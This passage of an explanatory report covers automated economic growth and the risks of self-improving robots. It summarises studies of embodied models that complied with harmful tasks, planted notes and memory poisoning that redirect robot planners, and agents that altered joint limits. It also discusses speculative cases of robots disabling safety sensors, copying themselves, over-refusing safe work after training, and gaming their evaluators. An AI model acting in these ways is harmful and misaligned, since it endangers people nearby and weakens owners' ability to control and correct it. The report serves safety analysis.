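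In the fastest cases, the early doublings take up most of the time. If k = 1 and the first doubling takes one year, the first two doublings take up three-quarters of the two years but only quadruple the number of robots. Evidence about the first few doublings would therefore matter more to a forecast than any argument about the later ones.

### Where growth would stop

Physical limits would eventually stop growth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* makes the same point about AI in general and adds that progress could slow well before reaching those limits.

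The third stage of the industrial explosion is nanotechnology, very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Small things are generally quicker to build than large ones. Bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use the animals as a guide because they have brains and can respond to their surroundings. They conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. These animals show that physics allows rapid self-copying, but a fruit fly makes only more fruit flies, and an economy also needs furnaces, ships and chip factories.

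A second calculation tests whether growth could reach such speeds before it hit the Earth's physical limits. Just 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body, about a billion times as many as manufacturers had made by 2025. If the cost trends continued over that range, the final doubling time would be a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the most aggressive. No factory could double in less than a second, so the aggressive case mainly shows that such cost trends can't continue that far.

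### Binder's input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, deals with the shoe-factory problem by tracking what each industry buys from every other. The US government publishes these purchases in input-output tables, a tool that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder uses the 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, to ask how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested everything it made.

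Suppose a single industry uses machines to make machines. It needs 60 cents' worth of installed equipment for each dollar of yearly output. Of that dollar, 50 cents goes to parts and materials and 10 cents to replacing worn-out equipment. The remaining 40 cents buys new equipment, so the industry can grow at a rate of 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67 a year. Its doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate, or about a year.

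With many industries, the same balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. Binder's computer program finds the mix of industries that allows the largest g, which economists call the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. Binder adds two industries to the tables, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres, and has them replace all human labour. He assumes no other new technology.

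The table shows the doubling times, in years, that follow from his growth rates. Each row adds a complication to the one above it.

| | Factories run as today | Day and night, with stops for maintenance | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
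| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. His headline doubling time of about a year is for an economy that consumes almost nothing. In the most cautious case in the table, doubling takes three years.

It would also take years to reach such rates, because the present economy makes too few of the goods that make other goods. Machinery is 1.1% of US output but would be 17% of the output of the fastest-growing economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the quickest transition between these two economies, measuring their size by energy output. With plausible construction delays and savings, energy output would first double in four to five years. In one such case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

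In his third part, Binder makes the economy grow faster without new inventions. He removes offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs, which only human workers need. He also allows cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a negligible part of the total. Some production methods from as early as 1947 are useful again because they used more workers and fewer machines. These changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, although Binder says several of the gains depend on uncertain figures.

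The one-year estimates of Binder and Forethought both start from the ratio of capital to output in American industry, and Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought thank Binder for suggesting their first method. The two estimates therefore don't independently confirm each other.

### Which inputs matter most

In Binder's own series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips raises the doubling time by about 70%, from 0.9 to 1.5 years, when factories run day and night. Growth would still be very fast, but the effect is as large as that of some complications he treats as serious. This seems to conflict with his statement that even a tenfold increase would make no significant difference.

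The cost of computing is the more doubtful of the two. Binder relies on an estimate that a computer needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second to match a human brain, but the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If the range extends equally above and below his estimate, the requirement could be 100 times higher, well beyond his tenfold test. He concedes in a reply to a reader of the series that a thousandfold increase could be a serious drag, but he doesn't expect such costs to last.

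Energy is a tighter constraint than metals. Oil reserves would be largely exhausted by the time the economy had built four times its present capital. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half, not counting construction delays. A reader pointed out, and Binder agreed, that four hours of storage isn't enough to keep factories running through the night, so a reliable solar grid would cost more. Copper would become harder to mine, but aluminium can replace it in most electrical uses.

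Construction delays become more important the faster the economy grows. The third part of the series includes a simple model in which equipment can build r times its own value in new equipment each year, but each new piece takes τ years to come into use. The growth rate g then satisfies

g × e^(gτ) = r

With r = 1 and no delay, the growth rate g is 1. A one-year delay cuts it to 0.57. If the machines then became ten times as productive, g would rise only to 1.75, about three times its previous value, because every new factory would still take a year to open. To speed up growth much more, better robots would have to shorten construction as well as do more work. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

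### Is the physical world a brake?

These calculations assume that AI can do all the work of a modern economy, including the physical work. Binder says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The strongest objections are about how AI would become able to do all this work in the first place.

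Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. But he doubts it would be all-powerful straight away, because it would first have to be integrated into physical systems. Much of the knowledge needed for that is tacit, meaning experts have never written it down. Davidson and colleagues agree that this is a problem in chipmaking, where specialists pass their knowledge "from master to apprentice", so AI has little to train on.

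Supply chains add to the uncertainty, because one missing part can stop a factory. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked whether production of the most advanced chips would hold everything back. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers can make up for long waits by building more capacity in advance. One unconvinced reader answered that this depends on whether money can speed up a very complicated industry. The reader seems right, since an input-output table records what a chip factory buys but not how many people know how to make it work, and an industry with a small share of capital can still delay everyone who depends on it. Binder also acknowledged that the tables might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

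Production could still grow a lot even if robots couldn't do every task. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran out. But this works only if those workers can learn the remaining task. If the task is adjusting a machine that only a few hundred engineers understand, freeing a million drivers won't help much.

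Trial and error is slow too. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* argues that designers have to build things, watch them fail and change them, because no amount of intelligence can fully simulate how materials behave. Binder's calculation leaves out this delay because it assumes that factories keep using methods that already work. But the first robot that can replace a human builder would be a new product, and so would the first factory that runs without people. Self-driving laboratories might speed up some of the trial and error, though they still have to wait for chemical reactions to finish.

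Others expect adoption to be the main delay. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are the best-known advocates of the view that AI will change the economy only as fast as organisations can adopt it. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* takes a similar view, predicting that robots will get much better in the coming years but that removing people from the economy altogether will take a long time. It criticises others for dismissing the delays with a vague appeal to competition.

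Binder replies that slow adoption would only postpone the explosion. He considers a few more years insignificant when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but they would matter a great deal to a government trying to prepare. He also notes that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. That is weak evidence about factories, because anyone can open a chatbot in a minute, while a new factory needs land, money, permits and a power connection.

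Some economists doubt that anyone would want so many goods. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of a pizzeria that keeps reinvesting its profits in making more pizza until its customers get tired of it. It also warns that models of explosive growth depend on machines never running into diminishing returns. Binder answers the first point by counting physical goods rather than their monetary value, and by noting that rival countries might build factories and weapons whether or not consumers wanted more. Demand would also take a while to run out, since giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

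Peter Bentley objects that recursive improvement requires better hardware and exhaustive testing in the real world. His objection applies to the speed-up, which needs new designs, but not to the simplest version of the explosion, in which factories make more copies of a robot that engineers have already tested. A larger fleet can do more tests at once, but when ENPIRE went from one robot station to eight, training became only two to three times as fast. Adding robots can't shorten some tests. A thousand robots can collect a thousand years of experience in one year, but none of it shows how a joint wears in its fifth year. If the robot population doubled every year and each generation had a new design, most robots in use would be less than a year old, and nobody would yet know how they age.

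### Material abundance

Davidson and Hadshar write that cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the comfort that only the wealthiest people have today. Binder thinks robots could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation. The machines that build factories could also build homes and hospitals, and robots could cook, clean and drive.

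His timetable is consistent with his other figures, but people would have to wait for more goods. In one scenario in the second part of the series, energy output grows eightfold in just under eight years. Consumption stays at today's level throughout, so almost all the extra output goes into more machines. If the economy reinvested only half its output, both the economy and the goods available to people would double every 20 months once it had adjusted.

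Life could eventually become cheaper, but Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first because investors would compete with households for construction workers, metal and machinery. More people might take factory jobs during the boom, while companies built the robots that would replace them.

Cheap goods also wouldn't reach everyone automatically. Persuasion describes an engineer at a leading AI company who suggested that advanced AI could soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. The essay objects that a lack of knowledge isn't what keeps those cities from having clean water. Robots could lay the pipes for much less money, which would help where cost is the obstacle. Where the obstacle is political, the outcome would depend largely on who controlled the robots.

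## How self-improvement in the physical world could cause harm

Robots that could build homes and hospitals could also do great damage, and they would give their owners great power. Some of the problems that could arise have already caused crashes, while others are predicted only by argument.

### Accidents after an update

In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones on test flights fell to the ground four minutes apart. A software update had made their lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, more prone to false readings in rain. The drones' software wrongly registered a landing and shut down the motors in mid-air. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) gives this account, based on US accident investigators' documents that Bloomberg obtained. Amazon had also left out backup sensors that an older model carried. Bloomberg's sources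 thought these would probably have prevented the crashes, but Amazon called the reporting misleading, according to Futurism's *Droning On*.

People wrote that update, but a self-improving system could cause the same kind of accident. It might make a change that improves one thing and makes another slightly worse, and its tests might not cover the conditions in which the worse part matters. If it then installs the change on every machine, they will all have the same fault.

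Tests are especially likely to miss rare faults. Suppose an update adds a fault that appears once in 10,000 hours of driving. A 1,000-hour test would miss it 90% of the time, but a fleet of 3,800 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would run into it about four times on the first day.

A software fix can also fail. Waymo robotaxis drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company issued a software recall in December 2025. On 6 November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The regulator said most of the reported incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave for installing the corrected software on all its cars, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The inquiry hasn't reached a finding, and Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

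Robots have had accidents of this kind, but in the known cases people wrote the updates. Self-improvement would add to the danger mainly by producing more updates. In Wang's simulated kitchen, 57 changes passed every test in a few weeks, and each could have a fault that the tests missed.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Restoring the old software would not have repaired the drones. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, that physical actions are typically irreversible, so robots need ways both to prevent failures and to limit the damage afterwards. A robot can also cause harm without a collision, for example by handing a knife to a toddler, a case given by Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation called Convergent Robotics.

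People also have very little time to step in. One of the drones lost power 66 metres up, and a fall from that height takes about four seconds. A car at 40 miles per hour travels 18 metres in one second. Nobody can approve a robot's movements one by one at such speeds, and any monitoring software has to be just as fast. People can still set limits in advance and review changes before the robot uses them, but a self-improving system may produce changes faster than anyone can read them.

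How fast a company can correct a faulty fleet depends partly on who owns the vehicles. On 20 April 2026, floodwater swept an empty Waymo robotaxi into a creek in San Antonio, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). The car's software had recognised the flood and slowed down, but drove in anyway, IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports. By the end of that day, all 3,791 affected cars had an interim update that restricted driving in bad weather. Waymo could act at once because it owned every car, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

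The update kept cars away from floods but didn't fix the fault, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it issued the recall. After at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove into closed motorway construction zones, the company similarly recalled 3,871 robotaxis and kept them off motorways until a fix was ready, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026).

Household robots would be harder to recall because they would have many owners, and some would be offline. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a fleet might require visits to warehouses, hospitals and homes, while a permanent network connection would create security and privacy risks. If the robots also learned on the job, a thousand of them might be running a thousand different versions of the policy after a year, and a fix that worked on one might not work on the rest.

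### Goals that leave out safety

If a self-improving system is scored on speed but not on near misses, a change that saves two seconds by swinging a knife past someone's hand counts as an improvement.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models completed household tasks, and how often they did so safely. The models planned a robot's actions in a simulator, with hazards built into the tasks. With a general reminder to consider safety, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. A check at the end of a task would miss some of the unsafe attempts because the final scene can look fine. For example, a robot might put an apple on a dirty plate and wipe the plate afterwards.

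Lu, Chen and colleagues also asked the models to list the hazards before planning.

| Model | Completed, general reminder | Completed safely, general reminder | Completed, hazards listed first | Completed safely, hazards listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 53.8% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 56.3% | 33.8% |

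Listing the hazards made Gemini 2.5 Pro safer, but the model completed slightly fewer tasks. A self-improving system that counted only completed tasks would reject the safer version. With the hazards listed, the other two models completed far fewer tasks and no more of them safely, so precautions also need testing before anyone relies on them.

Robots have pursued wrongly specified goals in simulation. In one case, a program knocked a carton flat and scored 100% for lifting it. Serious injury from a self-improving robot with the wrong goal is still conjecture. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical swarm of robots that get stuck in a jam and run people over while trying to free themselves.

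### Recognising a hazard and acting anyway

The models tested on IS-Bench failed mainly because they didn't notice the hazards. When Lu, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o exactly which safety conditions to meet, it met 91% of those that applied. Newer models are better at spotting danger, but they don't always respond to it safely.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed models computer-generated scenes of robots at work and asked them to choose the right kind of response, identify the risk and propose a safe next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got all three right in 56.1% of single scenes and 61.5% of sequences. GPT-6 Astra often failed to propose a safe next step. In sequences where the task was acceptable but needed precautions, its plan was inadequate 27.1% of the time even when it had judged the situation correctly. *CAPSafe* (2026) likewise found that strong models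 can detect unsafe actions accurately but struggle to plan long tasks safely.

Models also refuse harmful instructions much less often when they control a robot than in text. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), seven models refused 73% of harmful requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real two-armed robot, the models refused in 18% of the 612 trials in which they commanded the position of the grippers, and in 41% of the 252 trials in which they commanded the joints. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

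In many of these trials the model misidentified the object, so it didn't know the action was dangerous. But in 21 of 22 trials, Claude Fable 5.1 correctly read the labels on two household chemicals that are dangerous to mix, and it tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21. Another task was to put a pressurised can on a burner. In the 174 runs where a model complied, it never mentioned pressure, fire or explosion, although the same models cite these dangers when asked in text. Sun, Leet and colleagues used only five tasks with one wording each, so the exact percentages may not hold more widely, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

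Software agents behave in a similar way. *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* describes agents that work out that a move breaks a stated rule and then play it anyway.

More capable models may do more harm if nothing else changes. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested coding agents that controlled a robot arm in 36 simulated tasks. The agents never refused, and between 72% and 94% of their attempts ended unsafely, depending on the model and its settings. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of unsafe attempts when it reasoned least and the highest when it reasoned most, presumably because more reasoning made it better at completing the tasks. It also carried out all five harmful tasks on a real arm, with one trial of each.

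Safety training helps, but it can make a robot too cautious. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 examples. After training, neither model went ahead in any sequence that called for a refusal, a question, a precaution or human help, but both also held back in 72% of the sequences where it was safe to continue. The owner of such a robot would be tempted to make it less cautious, and a system that scored itself on completed tasks might learn to reduce its own caution.

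### Misuse and misleading text

A person with a harmful goal can ask a robot to carry it out. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports safety tests in which every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Perlo and colleagues write that prompts designed to get round a model's safety training have also worked on commercially available four-legged robots and driving assistants.

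People could misuse today's robots. Self-improvement could make misuse worse, because a robot could practise a harmful task until it succeeded, and might acquire skills that its maker never assessed.

Someone who can't give a robot orders may still be able to influence it with written text. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot's workspace with misleading notes in view and asked three AI models to plan a sorting task. The 5,670 trials included some with a harmless note. The misleading notes succeeded 29.4% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 27.0% with GPT-4o and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. In nearly all successful cases, the model mentioned the note in its written reasoning, so it had not simply misread the scene. No robot moved in these tests, and newer models may do better. Simple defences stopped at least three-quarters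 of the attacks, and masking all the text in the photograph stopped every one.

Robots sometimes need to read text in their surroundings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm whose model ignored a genuine handwritten warning about wet paint. In another test, words in a nearby artwork made the model refuse a legitimate request. Ignoring all text would prevent the second error, but the robot would then miss every written warning.

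Misleading text could do more lasting damage to a self-improving robot, because the robot may save what it did as a lesson. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "memory poisoning" when it is deliberate, and warns that it can cause repeated unsafe behaviour. Something similar happened by accident in simulation, when an agent in the SEAR benchmark saved hundreds of false successes as facts.

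### Machines that alter their own safety devices

Safety devices often slow a robot down. For example, a robot loses a little time whenever a sensor stops its arm because someone has come near. If the system scores itself on speed, disabling the sensor would raise its score and so count as an improvement. The system could do this if its software could change the sensor's settings or its arm could reach the sensor. Alt and colleagues warn that robots with access to their own hardware could remove safeguards in this way.

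Physical tampering of this kind is conjecture. There is more evidence for changes to settings. Some of Sun and Zhang's tests used planted text to get an agent to change the limits on a robot's joints, and the new limits stayed in force for later tasks. In the example they describe, the change only reduced the arm's range, which makes the robot less useful but not more dangerous. However, the agent could presumably raise limits as well.

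In 2026, software agents acted outside their authorised scope on several occasions. Robots increasingly run on the same kind of model, so it would be unwise to assume that they will respect a limit that exists only as an instruction. But these incidents don't show that a robot could defeat a physical guard. Agents are much better at writing code than at using hand tools, and someone in the room would probably notice the attempt.

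Designers can keep safety devices out of an agent's reach, as ENPIRE did by locking the evaluator and the safety limits. This becomes harder if robots also repair and build other robots, because a robot that services a safety device needs access to it.

### Copying without permission

ENPIRE's agents had permission to copy one another's changes, so a bad change could have spread between robots. A system could go further and copy itself without permission, either by installing itself on machines that nobody had assigned to it or by building new ones. It wouldn't need an instinct for survival to do this, because a second robot would help with a goal such as sorting as many parcels as possible.

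It is conjecture that robots could copy themselves, and Alt and colleagues treat robots that build physical copies as an extreme case. Building a robot's body takes motors, batteries and a supply chain run by people, who would probably notice missing parts. Copying software onto existing robots would be much easier, and switching off the original robot wouldn't remove the copies. The robots might not need to be identical, since the control programs in the RESET study worked on four different kinds.

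### Dependence on machines

As machines take over physical work, companies redesign buildings and streets to suit them, and people forget how to do the work themselves. Alt and colleagues say warehouses and ports have already been redesigned this way. They compare the result to cities built around cars, which planners now struggle to change back.

San Francisco had a small version of the problem in December 2025, when robotaxis stopped in traffic during a power cut and caused gridlock. The city still had plenty of human drivers. If it had relied on robots for deliveries, repairs and care of the elderly, the power cut would have done much more harm.

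Self-improvement could increase this dependence because the machines would keep changing after people had learned how they worked. Owners would also have little reason to read thousands of lines of new code, like those in Wang's kitchen robot, as long as the robot did its job.

Dependence on machines becomes dangerous when nobody can repair them, or when people have to accept whatever terms the owner sets. It isn't always harmful; few farmers could manage without tractors, for example. There are real early signs of dependence, but the idea that a whole society could lose the ability to function without robots is an extrapolation.

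### Economic and military power

Robot fleets need factories, spare parts and repair centres, which favours a few large companies. Perlo and colleagues argue that those companies would depend less on workers, who would lose much of their bargaining power, and that customers would come to depend on the companies. Self-improvement could widen the lead of the company with the largest fleet, because that fleet would collect the most experience, improve fastest and attract more customers.

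The evidence for that advantage is mixed. ENPIRE's training did not speed up in proportion to the number of robots, so a fleet ten times as large might train much less than ten times as fast. Some companies also publish their robot software, which helps smaller competitors. Researchers have found that conventional industrial robots can reduce employment, but the claim that self-improving robots would concentrate wealth in a few hands is conjecture.

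Anyone who wants to seize power by force today needs many soldiers to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse. Alt and colleagues argue that if robots replaced most soldiers, the number of people who had to agree to a coup could fall from thousands to a few. Armies already use AI-controlled drones to kill, but in 2025 Perlo and colleagues wrote that fully autonomous military robots were not yet in wide use. A robot army would still need people to supply and repair it, and they could also refuse, but their refusal would matter less if the robots could maintain themselves.

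A coup by a robot army is conjecture, but governments would have reason to worry about one before it became possible. Rival countries might also feel pressure to deploy military robots before engineers had made them safe.

### Why today's robots are less dangerous than this suggests

There are few general-purpose robots, and most are slow. Software can copy itself to another country without anyone noticing, but a humanoid robot that walks out of a factory has to get past people who can see it, and it will stop when its battery runs out unless it can recharge.

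These are good reasons to doubt that robots could soon copy themselves or take power on a large scale. They apply less to accidents and misuse, because a single machine can be enough to cause harm. Cars and drones are also fast, and Waymo alone provides more than half a million trips a week. Robots might not stay scarce for long if factories began to run without people.

Engineers also have decades of experience making machines safe. Feng and colleagues describe established standards for safety electronics and industrial robots, and a newer standard that limits the force, pressure and energy a robot may apply to a person. Such limits work no matter what the model outputs. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for more protection of this kind, including safety zones around people.

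These standards deal mainly with collisions, but robots can also do harm without hitting anyone. For example, an arm too weak to bruise a person could still put a pressurised can on a burner.

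## What theory says about predicting a system that changes itself

A limit on a robot's force is useful because it works even when nobody knows what the robot will do next. People can often predict the result of a machine's actions better than the actions themselves. They can also sometimes prove that a particular program will stay within a limit, but predicting how fast a feedback loop will run is much harder.

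### Predicting the result but not the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer can easily describe a character stronger than any real person, but to describe the ideas of a more intelligent character, the writer would have to come up with those ideas first.

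*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a spectator could always predict Deep Blue's next move, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move herself. Its programmers couldn't always predict its moves, because it played better than they did. But they knew it would try to win, and they could confidently predict that it would beat almost anyone.

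Suppose the spectator writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is in every position. A second program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to her percentages. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet she should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something she missed, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered. She is confident in Deep Blue because she knows its goal and its skill, and her percentages for single moves include neither.

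In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines riding to the airport through an unfamiliar city with a friend at the wheel. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To predict the arrival, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can drive, and knows the way.

People may be wrong about a self-improving robot's goal. The robot in Wang's simulated kitchen learned to park 0.85 metres from objects because its evaluator counted anything within that distance as reachable. Someone who assumed that the robot's goal was to pick things up would have predicted the wrong parking spots, but might have predicted the right ones after reading the evaluator's code.

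People may also be wrong about what the machine can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice playing a modern chess program. The novice can't foresee the program's moves, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. A robot arm that plays chess could do that. If the robot keeps acquiring skills, people may be relying on a limit it no longer has.

Even knowing a system's goal and skill isn't always enough to predict what will happen in the physical world. When a chess program chooses a move, the piece ends up where it should, but a robot can choose the right action and still drop a jar. Prediction is easiest when a task is simple and closed. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a more capable player has no better move to surprise them with.

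### Yampolskiy's stronger claim

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than any human, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can become safer but never 100% safe.

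The proof applies only to someone who tries to predict every decision by thought alone. Someone with a copy of the program could run it and see what it does, which is why Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* refers only to prediction "without machine aid". Running a copy works well for chess but less well for a robot, because a copy in a simulator won't meet quite the same friction, light or people. The proof also doesn't rule out predicting some decisions. For example, a weak chess player can predict that a strong program will take an undefended queen.

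Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and he quotes several critics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects competing superintelligences to behave in economically rational ways. He also expects that knowing their creators' values would reveal a lot about the outcome, which assumes that the machines end up with the values their creators intended. Michael Nielsen calls it "ridiculous" to claim that useful predictions are impossible, and suggests starting with what the laws of physics rule out. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes are predictable on a larger scale even though nobody can predict their details without running them step by step.

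Yampolskiy's argument is weakest where he infers that a system is unsafe because it is unpredictable. A chess program is harmless although nobody can predict all its moves. An industrial arm in a locked cage can often move in ways its engineers didn't expect without hitting anyone outside the cage. Yampolskiy is right that complete safety is impossible, but this is also true of ordinary equipment such as lifts and ladders.

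### Circuits that surprised their designers

Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a system surprises its predictor more as the difference in intelligence between them grows. But two experiments with electronic circuits showed that blind trial and error can surprise experts too.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reported evolving a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. He used a chip with logic cells that software can rewire, and allowed the circuit 100 cells but no clock, the component that normally synchronizes a digital circuit. A computer generated random wirings and tested each one on the real chip. It then combined the best ones, made small random changes, and tested the results, repeating these steps for thousands of generations.

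Many of the cells were unnecessary. But the circuit worked less well when Thompson held a few cells at a constant value, even though they had no wired connection to the output. These cells presumably influenced their neighbours through physical effects that digital designers try to suppress, such as small disturbances in the power supply. The circuit also worked less well when moved to another part of the same chip.

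In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steadily repeating signal. One of their circuits became a radio receiver instead. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, and amplified them to produce a repeating signal. This circuit could pass the test because the test measured only the output, not how the circuit produced it.

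The two circuits were surprising because a designer's usual model of a circuit leaves out stray effects like these. A simulator built on that model would leave them out too, so no amount of testing in it would have revealed them.

Robots that learn on real hardware could make similar discoveries. A policy trained on one arm might come to depend on the friction in one joint or the reflection of a lamp, and then fail on another arm or after someone moves the lamp. Testing each change on several robots in different rooms would catch many of these cases, just as moving Thompson's circuit to another part of its chip exposed a weakness.

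### What Rice's theorem rules out

Engineers have no general method for avoiding such surprises by reading a program and working out what it will do. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no such method can exist. His theorem covers any question about what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every possible program.

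Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, imagine a program that defeats any safety checker. Suppose a checker reads any robot program and outputs "safe" if the arm will never exceed a speed limit, and "unsafe" otherwise. Somebody then writes a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code. If the output is "safe", the program swings the arm faster than the limit, and if it is "unsafe", the program keeps the arm still. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

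The theorem still leaves engineers plenty of options. A checker can reject every program it can't prove safe. It will reject some safe programs, but it will never approve an unsafe one. Engineers can also write programs in a form that is easier to check. Melo and colleagues recommend starting from simple parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties.

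A filter on the output is one of the simplest designs. The model proposes an action, and a second program, which Melo and colleagues call the judge, approves it or replaces it with a harmless one. For a speed limit, the judge can be a single line of code that reduces any command above 0.25 metres per second to 0.25. The command stays within the limit no matter which model produced it. Which replacement is harmless depends on the machine, since switching off the motors may be safe for a robot arm but not for a drone in mid-air.

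Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing the judge. A program can easily compare two speeds, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every way to hurt someone in a kitchen. The filter also works only if the model finishes its computation. An AI agent runs a model in a loop that might never end, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the loop after a set number of steps.

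Real computers have finite memory, so an engineer could in principle avoid Rice's theorem by testing every possible input, but there are far too many to test in practice. Even a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible versions, a number with nearly 10,000 digits.

A proof about software also doesn't cover the rest of the robot. It can guarantee that the program never commands a speed above 0.25 metres per second, but not that a worn brake will hold.

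### When the program keeps changing

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. Even if engineers have certified the current version as safe, no general procedure can determine whether the next version will be. Whether a program turns itself into an unsafe one is a question about its behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies. Asking a more capable AI to check the program doesn't help, because someone would then have to check that AI.

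He also disputes Melo and colleagues' approach. He argues that engineers may be able to check one finite machine that is certain to stop, but a system that modifies itself could become any of an unlimited number of such machines. He concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, which would mean that no AI can be both fully general and permanently certified.

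This single-author preprint makes a good case that no procedure works for all self-modifying systems, but its conclusion is too strong if taken literally. If engineers put the speed filter in a separate chip that the robot can't reprogram, the certificate for the speed limit remains valid even if the robot rewrites everything else and its behaviour keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices because the robot is no longer free to change every part of itself, but few owners would mind that restriction.

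A fixed filter protects only against harms that somebody thought of in advance. Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, described a more ambitious aim in *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019). He wanted an AI that could build a successor too capable for people to check, and that people could trust to reason correctly about the successor's safety. He said that forbidding self-improvement, or allowing only safe forms such as memory upgrades, would sidestep the main problem. He admitted that researchers were still confused about the basic concepts.

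### Would a capable AI choose to improve itself?

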